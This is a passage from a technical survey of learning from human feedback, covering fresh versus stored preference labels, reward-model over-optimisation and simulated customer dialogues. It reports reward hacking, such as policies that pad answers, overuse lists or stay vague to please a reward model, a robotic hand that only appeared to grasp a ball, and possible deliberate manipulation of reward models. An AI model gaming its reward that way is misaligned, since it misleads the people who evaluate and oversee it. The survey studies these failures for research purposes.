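The second row is a reason to read the first cautiously. Doubling the number of labels shouldn't make a policy worse, yet on Reddit the policy trained on 60,000 labels lost to the one trained on 30,000. The choice of 1,024 texts adds an error of only about 3 points either way. Training adds more uncertainty, because two runs with identical settings can produce rather different policies, and repeating runs with human raters was expensive. The 64% win for fresh labels is not much larger than the 60% win for fewer labels, which apparently arose by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the fresh-label result because both tasks favoured fresh labels by about the same margin, but there are only two results.

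The paper is also inconsistent about the size of the difference. Its introduction gives 71% as the share of Reddit comparisons won by the policy with fresh labels, while its results table gives 64%. The 64% is safer to use because the paper explains how raters produced it. (The paper also gives 71% as the rate at which the same policy copied whole sentences, so the introduction may have repeated the wrong number.)

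Automatic scores are even less clear. ROUGE measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person. Fresh labels raised the average ROUGE score from 25.6 to 28.7 on news, but only from 11.1 to 11.2 on Reddit. Ziegler and colleagues warn in a footnote that the gap may be largely noise.

They also read some of the summaries and found that those from the policy trained on stored labels were often inaccurate. This difference is more meaningful than the raters' votes, because the raters would have counted more copying as an improvement.

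On the two style tasks, fresh labels made little or no difference. With 5,000 labels each, the policies trained on fresh and stored labels tied at 50% for cheerful continuations of a story, and fresh labels won 52% to 48% for vivid description. The continuations were only 24 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and policies with 20,000 labels did no better than those with 5,000. Ziegler and colleagues suggested that fresh labels might not have mattered because the tasks needed so little data, since language models can learn to recognise positive text from very few examples. A reward model that has learned to recognise cheerful text can still do so after the policy changes, but a summariser can start making mistakes that were rare before, such as swapping two people's names.

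### From continuous labelling to batches

Despite these results, Ziegler and colleagues decided against continuous labelling. Their system had to collect labels, retrain the reward model and train the policy at the same time, and a bug in any of these could break the whole run. They often had to switch the system to stored labels to find and fix a bug, then switch back. The need for quick answers also made it hard to check the raters, and the researchers often discovered a fall in label quality only after a run had ended.

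This drawback affected both sides of the comparison. The researchers had expected fresh labels to be crucial, so they collected even the stored labels through the same fast process. Collecting labels in advance normally leaves time to remove careless raters and redo their work, but this process didn't. The experiment may therefore understate what carefully checked stored labels can do.

Ziegler and colleagues proposed collecting labels in batches as a compromise. Developers would collect labels on the starting model's outputs, train the reward model, and keep it fixed while training the policy. They would then repeat the process with labels on the new policy's outputs. With four batches of 15,000 labels instead of a continuous stream of 60,000, labelers don't have to answer within minutes, and developers can inspect each batch before using it. They can also correct a bad reward model without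 running everything else.

Chatbot developers soon worked this way. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) called their version iterated online RLHF. Crowdworkers talked to the latest models and compared their answers, and the researchers used the new labels to train the next reward model and policy. The researchers deployed models from several stages of training at once, which gave crowdworkers a wider range of answers than one model would have.

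Another reason to repeat the process is that a weak model's outputs give the reward model few very good answers to learn from. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, explains that the reward model's scores can stop matching people's preferences in the high range, where a trained policy's answers end up. A reward model that has learned to distinguish a muddled recipe from a usable one may have little basis for choosing between two good ones.

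Bai and colleagues had two kinds of evidence that the new batches helped. Their final preference model, trained on all the data, gave later batches of outputs higher scores than earlier ones. This is weak support, because the same model guided the kind of training whose outputs it scored. More direct evidence came from crowdworkers, who compared policies from two training runs and preferred the one trained on a mixture that included labels from the repeated rounds.

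According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), both this project and Meta's Llama 2 repeated the process about once a week. The Llama 2 team started with 1.5 million comparisons from public datasets and kept them in the mixture throughout. A weekly batch of 50,000 new comparisons would make up only about 3% of that mixture unless the developers gave it extra weight, so buying fresh labels doesn't ensure they have much influence.

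Batches also suit tasks that involve actions. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), people asked a simulated agent to build towers from specific objects in specific places. The researchers collected 55,000 episodes with an agent that imitated people, labelled them, and trained a reward model and a new agent. They then had people interact with the new agent, added labels from these interactions to the old ones, and trained again. They described these two rounds as a proof of concept and left open how best to alternate training with human interaction.

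*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) states that most existing implementations collect preference data once and train the reward model on that fixed set.

### New outputs with the same labels

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind tested how much a policy gains from training on its own outputs without new human labels. They compared two ways of using the same set of labelled pairs. In one, they trained the policy directly on the pairs. In the other, they trained a separate preference model on the pairs, then used it to judge new outputs that the policy produced during training.

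Both policies started from the same model and used the same loss function. For a preferred output w and a rejected output l, this was

[β (log [π(w|x) / ρ(w|x)] − log [π(l|x) / ρ(l|x)]) − 1/2]²

where ρ is again the starting model. At β = 0.1, the loss is zero when the difference between the two logarithms is 5. The preferred output has then become about 150 times more likely relative to the rejected one than it was before training. The researchers tried several learning rates, penalties and training lengths for the policies on stored pairs but used a single fixed setting for the others, so the tuning favoured stored pairs.

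In these runs, a model with 11 billion parameters, trained on human preferences from public datasets, relabelled all the pairs and decided which policy won, with no human judges. The policies and the preference models that guided them had 770 million parameters. The large model's choices counted as correct, which made the comparison clean but left out all the difficulties of using human raters.

The researchers compared policies that had moved equally far from the starting model, measured by KL divergence. Policies trained on their own outputs generally did better at the same distance, and their best results were higher on all four tasks. The advantage was larger for summaries and helpful conversation than for chatbot comparisons and harmlessness. Both kinds of policy got worse after enough training.

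Tang and colleagues tested whether the on-policy advantage arises because a policy that keeps changing trains on a wider variety of outputs. They saved every pair from an on-policy run and trained a new policy on them. When the pairs stayed in their original order, the new policy learned almost exactly what the old one had. A little shuffling did no harm, but thorough shuffling removed most of the advantage, even though the pairs were the same. On the chatbot comparisons, shuffled pairs came much closer to the on-policy result. The outputs didn't have to come from the very latest policy, as long as they came from one at a similar stage of training.

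Better outputs didn't help either. The researchers generated new pairs with a policy that had finished its on-policy training, had the large model label them, and trained a fresh policy on those labeled pairs. The fresh policy barely improved on its starting point. Stored pairs worked better when at least one output in each came from the starting model. The model apparently learned more from comparisons close to its own outputs than from comparisons between two excellent outputs it would never have produced.

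Larger policies, with up to 11 billion parameters, narrowed the gap only slowly. Tang and colleagues also tried a loss that makes the preferred output more likely and ignores the rejected one. With this loss, the gap remained on two of the three tasks, but the shuffled pairs worked about as well as on-policy training. The order of the data therefore seems to matter most when the loss contrasts two outputs.

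### Better at choosing and worse at writing

A policy trained on preference pairs can also predict which of two outputs is preferred, by picking the one that has gained more probability since training began. Tang and colleagues found that policies trained on stored pairs predicted 60% to 70% of those pairs correctly. Policies trained on their own outputs predicted less than 50% correctly but wrote better answers. Among the policies trained on stored pairs, the more accurate ones didn't write noticeably better answers than the others.

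The loss function may explain this, because it requires only a large enough gap between the likelihoods of the two outputs. A policy can create that gap by making the preferred output ten times less likely and the rejected one about 1,500 times less likely. It would then choose correctly between them but be less likely to write the better one. Tang and colleagues observed that, over time, all their policies became less likely to write the preferred outputs in the stored data, especially the policies trained on stored pairs.

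When training makes both answers in a stored pair less likely, other answers become more likely. Suppose a policy initially writes each of two stored recipes 1% of the time, and training reduces the good one to 0.1% and the bad one to almost nothing. Nearly 2% of its answers are now different ones that nobody has compared. If some of them leave out the cooking time, that flaw may never show up in the stored pairs.

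A policy that trains on its own outputs soon produces pairs that include some of these new recipes, and the preference model can give them lower scores. As the policy improves, the comparisons use its latest outputs. The policy never has to learn to judge an old, fixed set of pairs well, so it can score below 50% on that set and still write well.

This protection depends on the preference model being right about the new outputs. Tang and colleagues found that the preference model became less accurate as the policy moved away from the data used to train that model. Training on new outputs can help the policy follow the preference model's existing standard, but someone has to label some of those outputs to correct the standard itself.

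### Few recent experiments use fresh human labels

Work from 2025 and 2026 has continued to test whether it matters which model wrote the outputs. *CroCo* (2026), which trains multilingual models on preference pairs, includes one such experiment. EuroLLM-9B improved in 10 of 14 settings when it trained on pairs it had written itself. When it trained on pairs from another model, aya-3B, with everything else unchanged, the gains were at most 1.7 points and often close to zero or slightly negative. This supports Tang and colleagues' result on newer models. It shows the value of training on a model's own outputs, but not whether asking people for new judgments helps.

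Other studies use a model as the rater to save money. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) relabelled its stored pairs with PairRM, a preference model it describes as a surrogate for expensive human preferences. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) notes that training on a policy's latest outputs requires a human annotator or a reward model to judge them repeatedly. It describes a cheaper alternative, in which developers generate one batch from the current policy before training and mix it with older pairs.

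The recent experiment closest to a test of fresh labels also used a simulated rater. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model at Google DeepMind. Their rater was a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It scored two outputs and chose one at random, with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula.

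In their version with stored labels, the rater compared only the starting model's outputs. The policy still trained on its own new outputs, which a fixed reward model scored. Unlike Tang and colleagues' comparison, this one therefore measures what repeated labelling adds to on-policy training. A second version got new labels from the rater every 400 batches of 64 comparisons (25,600 labels), so a run with 200,000 labels had about eight rounds. A third updated both the reward model and the policy after every batch. The second and third versions both did much better than the one with stored labels.

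The best version also chose which outputs to compare. For each prompt, the policy generated sixteen answers, and a hundred small networks attached to the reward model predicted the rater's choice for every pair. The rater then compared the pair on which these predictions varied most. If a prompt asked whether a comment was positive or negative, comparing "positive" with "Neutral." would be more informative than comparing "Positive." with "Positive sentiment.", since the last two give the same answer.

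With fewer than 20,000 labels, this version matched the result of 200,000 stored ones. Fresh labels, chosen comparisons and changes to the training algorithm together produced this tenfold reduction, so it can't all be attributed to freshness. One change to the algorithm was to add a small positive number to every training signal. This kept it from collapsing after a period of improvement, as earlier algorithms of this kind had. Choosing comparisons by disagreement doesn't always help. Christiano and colleagues had used a similar method with three networks, and it made the results worse on some tasks.

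Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels under their method would match a billion stored ones. They reached this estimate by extending fitted curves well beyond the experiments, which assumes that both methods would keep improving along those curves.

A simulated rater answers immediately and applies the same standard to every batch. The simulated rater also judged which final policy was better, so a policy that exploited its mistakes would have scored well. With human raters, updating after every 64 labels would bring back most of the difficulties that led the 2019 team to recommend batches.

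Few experiments separate the effect of fresh outputs from that of fresh human labels, and the 2019 comparison is still the closest to a direct test with people. A better experiment would train several policies on their own outputs with a fixed reward model, and several more with the same total number of human labels spread over a few rounds. Different raters with better instructions would judge the results. Repeating each run matters as much as using newer models, since chance alone may have produced the 60% to 40% result in 2019.

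### Which tasks need fresh labels, and how often

One batch of labels seems to be enough when the outputs are short and the reward model can detect the desired quality wherever it appears, as with cheerful text. Summaries and open conversation probably benefit from further batches, although the evidence from human raters is limited. Further batches are likely to matter most in long tasks where each action changes what the system encounters next. The Pong agents reached situations that their early comparisons hardly covered, and the same can happen when an agent working on a computer opens a program it has never used.

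Developers of such agents do refresh their data. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) describes a computer-using agent whose developers check what the current version fails to do before training the next. They add new recordings of people doing tasks and new demonstrations from updated teacher models, and they remove practice tasks that the agent has already mastered or still can't do. Every round of supervised training starts from the same earlier model. The new data are demonstrations, not preference labels, but the developers are responding to the same problem, which is that data chosen for one version of a system suit the next less well.

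None of the experiments with people varied only the interval between batches. Asghari and colleagues expect shorter intervals to help more but to require more retraining. Tang and colleagues found that slight shuffling does no harm, which suggests that labels needn't come from the latest policy. Weekly batches could therefore be frequent enough for a policy that changes slowly but too late for one that finishes training in two days.

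Developers could instead base the decision on the reward model's accuracy. If it matches 75% of human choices on the starting model's outputs, they can have people compare 200 pairs of outputs from the current policy and check whether the match rate has fallen. A fall to 65% would be about three times the typical random error for a sample of that size, and at 30 seconds per comparison the check would take 100 minutes of human time. Accuracy may fall because the reward model is out of date or because the policy's outputs have become more alike and harder to rank. Having two people judge every pair would help distinguish these causes. If they agree with each other as often as people did on the starting model's outputs, the reward model is probably out of date.

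## Experiments on optimising a reward model too hard

A developer who trains a policy against a fixed reward model has to decide when to stop. The reward model's score is little help, because it usually keeps rising after the answers have started to get worse. People could find the turning point by comparing outputs from many stages of the run, but measuring it precisely would take a very large number of labels. Researchers therefore mostly study over-optimisation by using a second model, instead of people, to judge the outputs.

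### A model that plays the human

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) took a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project, which they called the gold reward model, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as better. They then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels and kept the rest for testing.

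Next they optimised a policy against one of the smaller models and recorded the gold score at each stage. The smaller model was never trained on these later scores, so it was in the same position as a reward model trained on stored labels. The researchers, however, could see how good the answers were by the gold model's standard, which required only computation.

They optimised in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by letting the reward model pick the best of n answers (best-of-n selection). Both move the outputs away from those of the starting policy, and Gao and colleagues measured the distance as d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n they used the formula

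KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

so picking the best of 16 answers gives a distance of about 1.35.

### Where the true score peaks

Two simple formulas fitted the gold score R, measured as the gain over the starting policy:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b log d)

The numbers a and b depend on the reward model and on the method of optimisation. In the best-of-n formula, a is the rate at which quality improves at first, and b determines how quickly that rate falls. The score peaks at d = a/(2b), where it equals a²/(4b), and returns to zero at twice that distance.

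The following table works this out for a = 1 and two illustrative values of b.

| Distance d | Answers to choose from | True gain if b = 0.2 | True gain if b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 147 | 1.20 | 1.60 |
| 2.5 | 1,400 | 1.25 | 1.88 |
| 3 | 22,000 | 1.20 | 2.10 |
| 4 | 24 million | 0.80 | 2.40 |
| 5 | 196 billion | 0 | 2.50 |

Halving b doubles both the highest possible gain and the distance at which it occurs. Best-of-n would never reach the second peak in practice, because nobody would generate 196 billion answers to one question. It could easily pass the first peak, but choosing among 22,000 answers instead of 1,400 would lower the gain by only 0.05.

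Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it with up to 60,000. The formula predicted the new results well, which is stronger evidence for it than a good fit to data they had already seen. Their formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the starting policy, where it implies an infinitely steep improvement.

Reinforcement learning uses much more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a distance that is safe for one method can't be assumed safe for the other. When Gao and colleagues compared them at equal scores from the smaller reward model, the methods looked more alike, though reinforcement learning's gold score peaked somewhat higher.

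### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

These results are an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Random error in the reward model explains only part of the effect. If the reward model's score is the true score plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution, the expected true gain is a fixed fraction of the gain in the reward model's score:

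Var(true score) / [Var(true score) + Var(noise)]

With variances of 1 and 0.25, the fraction is 80%. A policy whose reward model score rises by 5 points has therefore improved by 4. The reward model overestimates the improvement, but further optimisation still helps.

For quality to fall, the reward model must err in a consistent direction on outputs unlike those in its training data. Gao and colleagues give the example of training data in which longer answers were always better. The reward model may learn to reward length without limit, and the policy will then keep adding text after it has stopped being useful. They attribute the b term mostly to errors of this kind. Carefully relabelling the original pairs would reduce the noise, but it wouldn't add any longer answers to the training data.

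### Larger reward models and more labels

Larger reward models withstood more optimisation. With the number of labels fixed, b fell smoothly as the reward model grew, while a stayed nearly constant in reinforcement learning. Policy size made less difference. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started higher, but the gold score peaked at almost the same distance for both.

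More labels also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Reward models trained on fewer did little better than chance, whatever their size. Training on four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, while going through the same comparisons four times instead of once didn't change it. The researchers found no simple formula for the effect of the number of labels.

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) looked for a scaling law with newer models. Its gold model had 70 billion parameters, and its smaller reward models had between 0.6 and 4 billion. The study varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and measured the highest gold score that each reward model allowed. This peak grew roughly in line with √(log M), which increases by only about 25% when M goes from 3,000 to 300,000.

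They also prove an upper limit on the gain:

gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of true quality among possible answers, K is the KL divergence the developer allows, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit has two parts because either the allowed optimisation or the amount of data can be the tighter constraint. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, so no analysis of them can identify an answer better than the best relevant one among those 2M. The best of many random draws from a normal distribution improves only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws.

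The limit suggests that the KL divergence should grow with log M, so a hundredfold increase in labels justifies about 4.6 more units of divergence. Optimising further brings no more true gain and risks a decline.

The experiments give stronger evidence that the peak grows slowly with M than they do for the exact formula. For the smallest reward model with error-free labels, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak and plain log M explained 99.0%. When the researchers added noise that reversed about a third of the labels, both formulas fit less closely, and log M fit slightly better for this model. They tested best-of-n selection and a mathematical approximation of reinforcement learning, but did not train a policy.

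The proof also assumes that someone chose the pairs before knowing anything about the quality of the answers. This fairly describes labels collected in advance, but not fresh labels on the outputs of a policy that earlier labels have already improved, because those outputs are better than random draws. The slow growth is therefore a reason to doubt the value of a larger stored dataset, but it doesn't show how much the same number of labels would help if people gave them in several rounds.

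### What the KL penalty can do

Most remedies for over-optimisation use only existing labels. The simplest is the KL penalty. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score at any given distance from the initial policy was the same with or without the penalty. The penalty made the policy stop moving away sooner, which had the same effect as ending the run early. They caution that this result could depend on their training settings.

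A strong enough penalty can prevent the decline but may also prevent much of the gain. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. With one reward model trained on these labels, they needed a penalty weight of 0.2 to stop the gold score from falling. The final policy was considerably worse than the one they got by combining a smaller penalty with several reward models.

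### Several reward models instead of one

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same output. Coste and colleagues trained five on identical labels, changing only the random starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the data. They then combined the scores by taking the average, by taking the lowest score, or by subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average:

combined score = average − λ × variance

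Suppose five reward models give one answer scores of 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and all five give a second answer 1.5. The first answer has the higher average, 2, because a single reward model overrates it. Its lowest score is 1, and with λ = 0.5 the penalty for disagreement reduces its combined score to 0. Both cautious rules therefore choose the second answer, which scores 1.5 under each. They work like the pessimistic methods in the theory of learning from stored data.

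In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 answers, ensembles of small reward models raised the final gold score by about 30% compared with single models when all the labels were correct, and by about 75% when a quarter of them were wrong. (The paper's abstract gives the largest gain as 70%.) The gold score never declined under the two cautious rules, but it did under simple averaging when some labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced the decline but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 removed the remaining decline without noticeably reducing performance.

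Tests on human labels were less encouraging. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then trained five reward models from each on human comparisons of Reddit summaries and chatbot answers. The reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out human comparisons. But when two reward models built from different language models each chose the best of 16 outputs, they chose different ones more than half the time.

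This disagreement makes an ensemble useful, so it matters how different the members are. The researchers used a larger reward model to measure how often summaries chosen by the smaller reward models beat summaries from the starting policy. Summaries chosen by a single reward model won 85.3% of the time on average. With an ensemble of five reward models built on the same language model, the figure was 87.3%, and with five built on separately trained language models, it was 90%. The last kind of ensemble takes a lot of compute, because it requires training several language models from scratch.

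Even in these ensembles, all the members shared some errors. About 8% of the chatbot answers in the human data contained lists, and lists were equally common among preferred and rejected answers. After reinforcement learning, about half of the policy's answers contained one. In another task, both the length of the summaries and the longest passage they shared with the source doubled. An ensemble trained to check factual accuracy led the policy to write shorter summaries with fewer numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that could be wrong.

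Disagreement between the reward models can't expose these faults, since the models agree on them. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate their uncertainty reasonably well for borderline cases but underestimate it for outputs far from the training data. A person reading a tenth consecutive answer formatted as a list could notice the problem without an estimate of uncertainty.

### Averaging and looking inside the policy

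Some methods save compute by getting several scores from one reward model. *PIRA* (Xue, 2025) gives a reward model the same answer with six differently worded judging instructions and averages the scores. It also repeats the last step of scoring twelve times with random parts of the scoring layer switched off. In a test with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, the gold score rose and then fell under an ordinary reward model but kept rising throughout the run under PIRA. The repeated last step adds only about 7% to the computing time, but using six instructions multiplies the compute needed for scoring by six.

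Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, try to keep the reward model up to date with the policy. Their reward model receives the text of an answer along with the policy's hidden states, the numbers that the policy's last layer computes as it processes the text. After each policy update, the method takes the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt and trains the reward model on them as if a person had preferred the higher-scoring one. It changes only a small part of the reward model, so it adds little computation.

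With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the policy, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic chatbot benchmark, rose from 28.4% to 34.5%. When the researchers replaced the hidden states with random noise, the win rate fell to 25.4%, so the states evidently carried useful information. The reward model's accuracy on held-out preference pairs also rose, from 72.3% to 78.6%.

But the new information is about the policy, and none of it comes from people. If the reward model overrates lists, the highest-scoring answer will often be a list, and the next round of training will reinforce the mistake. The held-out pairs came from UltraFeedback, which AI systems labelled, so the higher accuracy doesn't show better agreement with people either. The win rates were measured on finished policies, so they don't show whether quality would have fallen in a longer run.

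### Asking again during training

Relabelling, in which people compare the current policy's outputs between stages of training, is the one remedy here that can add human judgement. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If training covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score is

R(d) = d(a − b log d + b log k)

This is b d log k higher than the score after a single stage. At the distance where the single-stage score peaks, two stages raise the gain by 69% and four raise it by 139%.

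Gao and colleagues did not test this projection, which depends on generous assumptions. It adds up the distances covered in each stage and keeps a and b constant. Since b depends on the amount of data, keeping it constant probably means collecting a full set of labels for every stage. Four stages would then need about four times as many labels as one, and part of the gain would come from the extra labels. The formula must also fail when the stages become very short, because otherwise endless relabelling would produce endless improvement.

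Relabelling affects the b term, which captures errors about unfamiliar outputs, but does not reduce the loss from noisy labels. This fits the experiments with batched fresh labels, in which the benefit came from judging outputs that the earlier data had hardly covered. Coste and colleagues left open whether ensembles would still help a developer who relabels regularly. Ensembles and relabelling could work well together, because disagreement within the ensemble would show which outputs people should label first, although it would miss faults that all the reward models share.

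### Training without a separate reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports over-optimisation in three methods that have no separate reward model: direct preference optimisation (DPO), IPO and SLiC. The experiments used models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and over-optimisation appeared consistently at different limits on the KL divergence.

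Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the policy's own probabilities to the same limited set of preference pairs, so it makes errors about outputs the pairs don't cover, just as a separate reward model does. Without a reward model, the developer also loses a convenient warning, because there is no reward score to check for signs that it is diverging from an independent judgement.

### How far a simulated judge resembles people

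*AlpacaFarm* (2023) presents a simulated setting for developing methods that learn from comparisons. A language model much more powerful than the ones under study supplies the preferences in place of paid annotators. This substantially reduces the cost of research and the time needed to try an idea. The simulated annotators agreed well with human ones and shared some of their biases, including a preference for long answers and lists, but they also had biases of their own. The human comparison came from only 13 crowdworkers, so it is weak evidence about people in general.

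In this project, the training settings that worked best with simulated feedback differed from those that worked best with human feedback. A developer who used a simulation to decide how long to train could therefore stop at the wrong point. Under the best-of-n formula, if the true score peaked at d = 5 in the simulation but at d = 2.5 with people, stopping at d = 5 would leave people no better off than with the starting policy.

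Simulations also count some human errors as correct judgements. The gold score is the experiment's final measure of quality, so an answer that impresses the gold model with an invented source counts as a better answer. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design measures only the gap between the reward model and the labels, not the gap between the labels and what people want. As an example of the second gap, they mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as though it was grasping a ball. A policy that exploits both gaps would do worse than their curves suggest.

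Eisenstein and colleagues' main evaluator was larger than the other reward models but was trained on the same human comparisons. When they also used a separate language model that had not been trained on those comparisons, they found more cases in which further training made the answers worse. An evaluator trained on the same data as the reward model is therefore likely to show answer quality peaking later than an independent evaluator would.

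Unlike a human rater, a gold model doesn't get tired. Reversing a quarter of its labels at random imitates the amount of human disagreement but not its pattern. A tired rater makes more mistakes on long answers than on short ones and may begin to favour whichever answer is easier to read. A reward model can average out random reversals, but it will learn a consistent preference for answers that are easier to read.

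The policies in the 2022 experiments were also too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. Gao and colleagues warned that their formulas might not hold for systems that can do so.

Finally, a gold model's standard stays the same throughout the experiment. It scores each answer separately, so a list gets the same score the five-hundredth time it appears as it did the first time. People who saw half of a chatbot's answers turn into lists might decide they had never wanted so many, and a developer still asking them for feedback could add that to the guidelines before the next round.

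## How corrective dialogue is simulated

Reward models return scores, whereas a person who finds a fault usually describes it and expects the system to fix it. Developers can produce such exchanges in bulk in several ways, most of which don't involve a person.

Suppose that on Wednesday 7 October a customer asks an airline's assistant for a flight to Lisbon "next Friday", and the assistant books Friday the 9th. She writes back that she meant the 16th, because her sister is getting married there on the 17th. Five common procedures would each record this mistake differently, and some would leave most of it out.

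### Critique and revision under written principles

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train a harmless chatbot at Anthropic without human labels of harm. They wrote 16 principles about harm and gave a chatbot trained only for helpfulness about 183,000 prompts meant to provoke bad replies. After each reply, they drew a principle at random, asked the chatbot to criticise its reply using that principle, and then asked it to rewrite the reply. They did this four times per prompt and trained a new model on the rewritten replies.

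These principles would not have covered a wrong date, but a developer could add one about settling unclear details before booking. The critique might then be that the assistant had picked a Friday without asking, and the revised reply might be a question about whether the customer meant the 9th or the 16th. The training example would contain only her request and this question, without the wrong booking or the critique, so the new model would learn to give a better first reply but would get no practice responding to a correction.

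In the next stage, the new model wrote two replies to each prompt, and another model chose between them according to a principle. The researchers recorded the choice as a probability. In the booking example, the label might be 80% for asking about the date and 20% for booking immediately. A preference model learned from these labels and from 135,000 human comparisons about helpfulness, so people still decided what counted as a helpful reply. The researchers then trained the chatbot against the preference model's scores, as in ordinary RLHF.

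Crowdworkers judged the resulting chatbot less harmful than one trained on human labels of harm. But the comparison gave the AI labels an advantage. The human labels came from an earlier project whose raters had rewarded evasive replies, while the researchers told the crowdworkers in the final test to prefer replies that engaged with the question.

The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were still generally less harmful. For large models, skipping the critique made little difference. Too much training also led models to use stock phrases, for example telling people that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

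Anthropic rewrote its constitution in January 2026, replacing a list of separate principles with a long document that explains the reasons behind them. According to Anthropic, Claude uses this document to write conversations and suitable replies and to rank possible replies, all of which can be used to train later models. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that demonstrations of good behaviour were often not enough, and that teaching Claude to explain the reasons for that behaviour worked better. Training on prompts very similar to a test improved results on that test but not on a separate assessment. Similarly, examples of asking which Friday a customer means might teach an assistant only about Fridays. The reason for asking is that a wrong guess can make someone miss a flight, and this also applies to the spelling of a passenger's name.

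### A simulated customer with a hidden goal

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents that serve customers of an online shop and an airline, with a language model playing the customer. The agent has a policy document and tools for reading and changing a database. The simulated customer has an instruction, hidden from the agent, that sets out who the customer is, what they want and how they behave. One instruction describes a customer who wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items, and who is "in debt and sad today, but very brief".

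In the booking example, the instruction would include the date, 16 October. If the agent books the 9th and reports that date, the simulated customer can object. But it sees only the agent's messages, not its tool use. If the agent just writes that the flight is booked, the conversation contains no sign of the mistake, and the simulated customer may well end the chat. A real customer would probably notice the date in the confirmation email.

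At the end, a program calculates the reward:

r = r_action × r_output

The first factor is 1 if the database exactly matches the single correct outcome, and otherwise 0. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the required information, such as a price. The record of the wrong date therefore consists of the conversation, the changes to the database and a final 1 or 0.

An agent that corrects its mistake may still score 0. If it cancels the flight on the 9th and books another, the customer has the flight she wanted, but the database may contain a cancelled reservation that is missing from the correct outcome. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent can also score 1 after breaking the shop's rules by processing a return without asking the shopper to confirm it.

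An automatic check needs one correct outcome, so the researchers rewrote each instruction until it allowed only one. A real customer would normally decide after seeing the fares, but the simulated customer needs a rule for deciding before the conversation starts. The researchers also ran every shopping task more than 40 times and checked for ambiguous instructions in those on which the agent rarely succeeded.

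The simulated customer's wording varies, so researchers can repeat a task to see how reliable the agent is. If c of n trials succeed, the estimated chance that k trials would all succeed is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n. With six successes in eight trials, the chance that two trials both succeed is 54%, while the chance that at least one does is 96%. In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single trials on the shopping tasks and about 25% of the time in all of eight trials. If every task had been equally hard, the second figure would have been only 2%, so the agent must have been reliable on some tasks and poor on others.

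*J-tau* (2026) reports that, even after revisions, the benchmark contains tasks that are unsolvable or have no single fixed answer. A newer version, which *MUA-RL* (2025) describes, adds 114 telephone support tasks in which the customer also has tools. The simulated customer can check a phone's settings and tell the agent something it didn't know, although the phone is also simulated.

### Training an assistant to look ahead

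Ordinary RLHF usually scores each reply by itself, which can make an immediate booking look better than a question. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, instead scored a reply by simulating what would happen after it. Their reward is the average, over several simulated continuations, of

R = task score − min(λ × tokens, 1) + judge's score

The task score measures how closely the final result matches a stored solution. A second term penalises long conversations, and an AI judge scores qualities such as engagement from 0 to 1. The researchers simulated three continuations of up to two further turns each and averaged their scores.

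Suppose λ is 0.0005, the value used for programming and mathematics. One reply books the 9th. The simulated customer notices the mistake in one of three continuations, so the average task score is 0.33. If the conversation takes 300 tokens and the judge gives it 0.3, the reward is 0.33 − 0.15 + 0.3 = 0.48. Another reply asks which Friday the customer means, and she answers correctly every time, so the average task score is 1. With 400 tokens and a judge's score of 0.8, the reward is 1 − 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.6. If the replies had been scored immediately, neither would have earned a task score, because one booked the wrong date and the other booked nothing. A developer can store the two replies as a preference pair, with the question preferred, or use the reward directly in reinforcement learning.

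GPT-4o-mini played the user. For writing tasks, its prompt included the finished article that the user was supposed to want. The prompt also included instructions to make vague requests at first, make occasional mistakes and avoid copying the article.

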